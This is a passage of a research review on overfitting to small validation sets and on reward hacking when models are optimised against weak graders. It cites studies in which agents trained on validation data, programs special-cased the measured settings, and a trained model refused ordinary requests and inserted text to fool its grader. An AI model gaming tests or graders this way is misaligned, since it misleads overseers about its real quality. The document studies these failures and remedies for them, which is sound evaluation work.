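Bertran and colleagues also made the agents overfit by giving them the validation examples themselves and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. These 38 results, and 6 of the other 64, could not be reproduced from a short summary.

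This evidence is reassuring for large test sets with reliable labels. In the two experiments without deliberate overfitting, every validation set had at least 5,000 items, but many evaluations that use model graders have fewer than 500.

### Searches on a few dozen tasks

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of much smaller sets in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. Their agent searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. Two small models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, graded whether the answer was right and whether the cited sources supported it. The team improved the agent's prompts with GEPA, a program in which a language model reads records of the agent's attempts and rewrites the prompts. GEPA used 24 tasks for training and 24 for validation. The team selected the prompts with the highest validation score and tested them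 on 500 tasks about other topics. They ran the whole search three times in total. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Search | Gain on the 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 |

The improvement was real in every search, but the validation tasks overstated it by 0.03 to 0.16. Memorisation seems unlikely to explain this, although training questions and their answers made up nearly half of the text in the first search's winning prompts. The validation tasks covered different topics from the training tasks, and the gain on the training questions themselves was only 0.090.

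Lumer and colleagues instead attribute the overstatement to selection on noise, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. The gain varied so much between tasks that an average over 24 of them has a standard error of about 0.065. The first search's overstatement of 0.12 is less than two standard errors, and picking the best of seven candidates makes an overestimate more likely.

Most of this noise probably came from the small number of tasks rather than from the graders. In a side experiment, scoring everything three times during the search left the overstatement about the same (0.049, compared with 0.043 for scoring once). This is weak evidence because each setting had only two searches.

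A gain can also disappear entirely when new tasks are added. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, applied GEPA to an agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Programs check the results, so no model grader is involved. The agent's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. After ten new tasks were added to the set, the optimised agent passed 54.5%, slightly below the original agent's 56.8%. GEPA had expanded the optimised agent's prompt from 5 lines to 103, mostly with lessons from particular tasks.

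These samples are very small. Each agent attempted each task twice, so the gain was two more successes in 24 attempts, and the loss on the new tasks was three fewer successes in 20. GEPA recovered to 72.7% after a second round of optimisation on all 22 tasks, but there were no further tasks on which to test whether that gain would hold.

Meta Harness, which rewrites the agent's code, made general changes and did better on the expanded set (68.2%), then fell to 59.1% after its own second round. The best method at every stage rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. That method is a product of the company where Wang and colleagues work, so an independent test would be useful.

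### Solutions built for the measured settings

Not all overfitting comes from random noise. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading models write programs for a graphics processor. A loop ran each program on a few settings and kept it if it scored better than the previous best. Of the 53 final programs that were at least 5% faster than the starting program, 16 lost that advantage or gave wrong results on a setting the loop had never used. Nine of these treated the measured settings as special cases, which Gallego calls fingerprinting.

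In one task, for example, one parameter was 2 in every measured setting. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that value, and its program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original during the search, but at only 90% of the original speed on a setting where the parameter was 3. Nobody had asked the models to exploit the test. Repeating the measurements would not have revealed the problem, because the program really was faster on the measured settings.

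Three task descriptions had accidentally disclosed the setting reserved for the final check, and some models wrote special code for that setting too. When Gallego removed the disclosures and ran the search again, the special code disappeared. On one task, the program's speed in the final check fell from 2.3 times the original program's to 0.68 times.

A prompt full of advice about individual test questions may be the closest equivalent in a language-model evaluation. The other 37 programs kept their advantage in the new setting, so most of the gains were real.

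### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to use separate labels for tuning and reporting. An evaluator with 200 labels could choose a grading prompt using 100 of them and measure its agreement with the other 100. At an agreement rate of 80%, reporting on 100 labels instead of 200 widens the margin of error from 5.5 points to 7.8. The evaluator should test only one prompt on the reporting labels. Testing three equally good finalists there and reporting the best result would overstate agreement by up to 3.4 points on average. Related items also need to stay in the same set, which is why Lumer and colleagues did not split topics between sets.

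Fresh test items protect against overfitting to the old ones, but they can be expensive. The financial professionals in Krumdick and colleagues' study spent about an hour on each question, so at that rate 200 new ones would take about 200 hours. Setting some items aside at the start is cheaper, though it leaves fewer for development. Running the system on test items also costs money. Lumer and colleagues used 240 agent runs in their prompt search, then 1,000 to test the original and optimised prompts on 500 tasks.

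New items may be harder or easier than the old ones, as the ImageNet replication showed, so the evaluator should run both the old and new versions of the system on the new items and report the difference. Gallego adds that the new items must differ in ways that neither the system nor its developer could have guessed.

Limiting the number of queries, or what each one reveals, makes a test set last longer but hides small improvements. One version of the Ladder sets its margin from the data and requires a gain of more than one standard error. With 200 items and the typical variance of a paired comparison, that is about 3.5 points. Developers can also avoid the limits by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

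Evidence is mixed on whether limiting feedback harms performance. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiments did as well with yes/no answers as with scores. But when Lumer and colleagues replaced GEPA's detailed feedback with a single number, the average gain on new tasks over two searches fell from 0.075 to −0.021. The results may differ because the agents in the first study could still examine their training data in detail. A developer could therefore allow detailed feedback on training tasks and restrict it on the validation set.

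A final test by a strong grader on unused items can be fairly cheap because it covers only the chosen version and the one it would replace. Detecting an improvement from 0.50 to 0.55 with 80% power takes about 780 shared items at the same typical variance. Grading both versions costs about $44 with the top commercial model, or takes 26 hours of human work at a minute per response. If the new version fails and the developer changes it, the next final test needs new items.

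Regrading with a stronger model can also expose gains that came from exploiting the small grader's errors, which fresh items alone would not reveal. Lumer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 regrade the citations for 12 of their new tasks. The gain was 0.129 under Opus and 0.069 under the small graders, so there was no sign that it came only from exploiting the small graders' errors, although 12 tasks are too few to rule this out.

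## When a system is optimised against a small grader

Testing on new questions can reveal gains that came from luck on the old ones, but it can't reveal gains that came from the grader's mistakes, because a grader that wrongly passes a certain kind of answer will usually pass the same kind on new questions. If developers keep whatever scores well, they gradually select for such answers. The result is grader exploitation, in which the score rises because of the grader's errors rather than better responses.

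The grader from the earlier examples (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7) gives a score of 0.66 to a system that is right 60% of the time. Suppose training makes the system's wrong answers more plausible without increasing the number of right ones, and the grader's specificity falls to 0.2. The score rises to 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.86, on old and new items alike. A Rogan–Gladen correction with the original error rates raises the estimate to 0.93, even further from the true 0.60.

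As its main check, *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) showed that scores from the training grader also rose on held-out prompts. This is good evidence that the gains did not come from memorising prompts, but exploiting the grader would have produced the same rise.

Developers optimise against a grader in several ways. In best-of-N selection, a system writes N responses to one question and the grader picks one. Prompt optimisation searches for instructions that raise the average grade. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters over hundreds of steps to make highly graded responses more likely, so the trained model can produce responses that the original would almost never have written.

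### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection needs a grader that can tell apart several responses to the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a grader can look adequate overall and still do this badly. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 within a single prompt. Picking the top-scored response gave 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect pick would have given.

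Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Some prompts get poor responses from every system, and a grader that gives those responses low scores will have a respectable overall correlation even if it can't help choose among responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs it scored were ties. If four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the grader scores them all the same, the choice is random and the chosen response will have an average quality of 0.74.

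Landesberg then compared five graders on 500 prompts:

| Grader | Correlation overall | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The cheap GPT-4.1-mini did nearly as well as Claude Sonnet 4. Recalibrating the scores raised the overall correlations by about 23% but didn't improve the choices, because the order of the responses stayed the same. Asking GPT-5 which of two responses was better raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61% on a set of 7,000 pairs, some very easy. But with four responses and a fixed token budget, pairwise comparison did worse than scoring.

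A larger N gives the grader more chances to pick a response it overrates. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then grade them. With one program per problem, the grader's pass rate was 20 points above the true pass rate on hidden tests. When it chose among 16, the difference was 59 points, and the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. Qwen3 8B, choosing from the same programs, overstated the pass rate by 38 points.

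### Reward-model size and overoptimisation

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a grader trained to predict which response people will prefer. Gao and colleagues let a 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller graders. The large model's score, which they treated as the truth, rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N selection it followed

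$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}}$$

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the system from its original behaviour, *α* is the initial rate of improvement and *β* the strength of the later decline. The true score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, for example, the peak comes at about 150 responses. Halving *β* doubles the height of the peak and moves it to about 24 million responses, so in practice the decline would never appear.

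For reinforcement learning, the formula was *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*). Larger reward models led to higher true scores, almost entirely because *β* was smaller. Overoptimisation was not noticeably worse when the language model being optimised was larger.

The decline means that the highest scores go disproportionately to responses the grader badly overrates. Ordinary selection on noise, described earlier, can't explain it, because well-behaved noise only makes the true gain smaller than the measured gain. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same eventual decline in best-of-N selection. It reduced the decline by picking responses at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one.

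*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an equally clean rule for the amount of training data.

### Training against a small grader

In the reinforcement learning experiments below, the model writes several responses to each question, the grader scores them, and training makes the ones that score above average more likely. If all the responses get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore compares how often each grader gives every response the same score.

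In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems against fixed graders that had no answer key. The table shows results for the 0.5B model on 200 problems outside the training data, before training and after 150 steps.

| Grader | Accepted by the grader | Actually correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 35 → 91 |
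| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 24 → 66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 14 → 25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 27 → 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 27 → 58 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 29 → 98 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 26 → 73 |

Within each family, the larger grader was harder to exploit. Across families, size was a poor predictor, since the gap was 25 points with Qwen2.5 7B and 73 points with OLMo 2 7B. A grader's ability to separate right from wrong answers before training was a better predictor, although Wang tested this on only 12 combinations of model and grader.

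Wang also trained both models with the answer key as the reward. The 0.5B model ended at 32%, so the weak graders caused the collapses in the table, but the lack of improvement can't be attributed to Qwen2.5 7B. The 1.5B model gained 5.4 points with the answer key but showed no clear gain with any of the graders.

In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3 4B graded its own answers to similar problems and trained on the verdicts. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Other graders also accepted more of its wrong answers after training. Qwen3 14B's acceptance rate for them rose from 57% to 77%, and a panel of three model families that had to agree still accepted 55%.

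Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's written reasoning. Low accuracy allows a larger gap, because a grader can't overstate a score by more than the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason and was right 84% of the time before training, the gap afterwards was only 9 points.

Models can exploit rubrics too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, with either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as grader. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

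| Grader used in training | Medical: new credits rejected | Science: new credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as passing a response that met only half of a two-part criterion. On HealthBench, the model trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, but larger models trained against GPT-4o-mini on the medical questions showed the same pattern.

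A larger grader may only delay the problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned Qwen3 graders of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on labels from gpt-oss-120b. They trained other models against these graders and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. When the graders scored without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own grader while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger graders, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell.

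Models trained against graders of 4 and 8 billion parameters that had learned to reason from gpt-oss-120b also scored highly with gpt-oss-120b, so these graders seemed to solve the problem. But when Liu and colleagues read one such model's responses, they found it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the grader. The same model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, so high scores from two strong graders did not prove that its responses were good.

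Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of grading error matters more than its frequency. In one study, reversing the rewards on a random 40% of questions lowered a model's final accuracy only from 76% to 72%. In another, a checker that wrongly rewarded any response containing one particular word reduced accuracy from 86% to below 1%. A model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one, so a grader's agreement rate is a poor predictor of how well it will hold up when a model is trained against it. Nearly all the training studies in the review used Qwen models, so the conclusion may not generalise to other models.

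### Optimising prompts

There is less evidence on prompt optimisation, but it is somewhat more reassuring. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used Llama 3.3 both to guide its search and to score the resulting prompts, which averaged 4.68 against 4.50 for a rival method. Graders from other model families rescored the same outputs against reference answers, and the new prompts still scored higher under every grader. In Lumer and colleagues' small check, described earlier, the gain was also no smaller under a stronger grader. A prompt search tries far fewer variations than reinforcement learning, so it may have fewer chances to find a grader's weaknesses.

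The choice of grader still affects which prompts score best. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that prompts tuned with a lenient grader transferred better to a strict grader than prompts tuned with a strict grader did to a lenient one. It recommends tuning with lenient graders, but it compared few graders and did not measure the uncertainty in its prompt scores.

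### Making the grader answer first

A grader shown a plausible answer tends to accept it, even when it could have solved the problem itself. In commit-first grading, the grader must write down its own answer before using the candidate's, and it accepts the candidate's answer only if the two match. Zhou found that Qwen3 4B accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution with the candidate's answer in view, and 1.2% when it had to commit first. A commit-first grader can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-pass rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems.

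*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) examined the default graders in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 relevant configurations used commit-first grading, and nine used the ineffective instruction to work through the problem with the candidate answer in view.

Gozel then ran a search against one of the defaults. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for twelve rounds, and the two best in each round became the starting point for the next. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from the grader. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

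| Task | Grader | Default grading | Commit-first grading | Grader's own solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | Claude Opus 4.8 | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Merging intervals | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Parsing durations | Claude Opus 4.8 | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | 0 of 3 |

On the interval task, Opus under default grading quoted the faulty line of code as a reason for full marks. Commit-first grading removed the problem there but made it worse on the duration task, where Opus's own solution was wrong. In one run, the final programs passed 66.7% of the hidden tests, the same share as Opus's solution, while their average score was 0.99. Krumdick and colleagues' experiment showed the same weakness, as a grader's own answer was a poor answer key whenever it was wrong.

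The smaller Haiku resisted exploitation on the interval task because it could reliably solve that task. Competence therefore depends on the combination of grader and task, and an evaluator can test it cheaply. Gozel asked each grader to solve each task three times and checked the solutions with hidden tests, which cost 3 pence for Haiku and 15 pence for Opus. Three attempts are too few for a precise estimate, though. Opus solved the interval task only once, so its perfect commit-first results there may be partly due to luck.

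The evidence comes from two small programming problems, because two further tasks were too easy to show any exploitation. Zhou's coding test also suggests that very small graders may not benefit. Committing first reduced the 8B grader's overstatement from 38 to 23 points but increased the 1.7B grader's from 59 to 64. The method needs answers that can be matched, which rules out most open-ended writing.

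### Rubrics that reduce false passes

A rubric can direct a grader to evidence of failure. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B grade logs of customer-service agents. A program revised the rubric by comparing the grader's verdicts with the true outcomes of labelled runs. Under the new rubric, the grader had to check, for example, whether an order had actually gone through.

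On 62 new runs, 52 of them failures, false passes fell from 9 to 6. The grader still recognised only 2 of the 10 successes, and Youden's J rose only from 0.03 to 0.08, which is close to useless. The improvement in overall agreement was not statistically significant, and Quinn and colleagues did not test whether the rubric would remain reliable if a system were optimised against it.

Liu and colleagues tested this with rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b. The rubrics raised a fine-tuned 14B grader's agreement with that model from 0.88 to 0.90, but the model being trained still exploited the grader. A rubric can also omit things that matter. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% without it. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and the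 trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims.

### Separate graders, tests and human readers

The most direct check is to have a separate audit grader, never used in the optimisation, score the same responses at regular intervals. If the small grader's score rises by 20 points and the audit grader's by 5, up to 15 points of the gain may come from exploiting the small grader. At the earlier price of 2.8 cents per label, scoring 300 responses at each of 18 checkpoints with the top commercial model would cost about $150. With 300 responses per checkpoint, the change in pass rate between two checkpoints has a margin of error of up to about 8 points.

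An audit grader loses its value once it becomes part of the reward. When Zhou trained a model against the unanimous verdict of three graders, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth grader, not used in training, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. Auditing with a different model family should help, but models share many errors, and Liu and colleagues' results show that a strong grader can also be misled.

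Programs that check facts about a response are harder to exploit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes automated prompt optimisation at a company where such checks can overrule the model grader. An early version lacked these checks, and the optimiser replaced a grader's entire rubric with a placeholder. The grader stopped returning ratings, the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the broken prompt. A simple check of the output format would have caught this. Wahi also plants test cases that a system can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score shows that it cheated.

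Programmatic graders also have gaps. Every program in Gozel's interval runs passed the visible tests, and Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a well-known programming benchmark in which an automated attacker found wrong code that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks.

People therefore still need to read some responses. Reading 100 random responses gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a pattern that occurs in 3% of all responses. Automated auditors can help choose which responses to read. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a grader and provides a detector for exploitation in the training responses.

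Human readers should also label a new sample of responses from the latest version of the system, because training the system changes the grader's error rates. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring these rates on the system's responses at the start and end of training.
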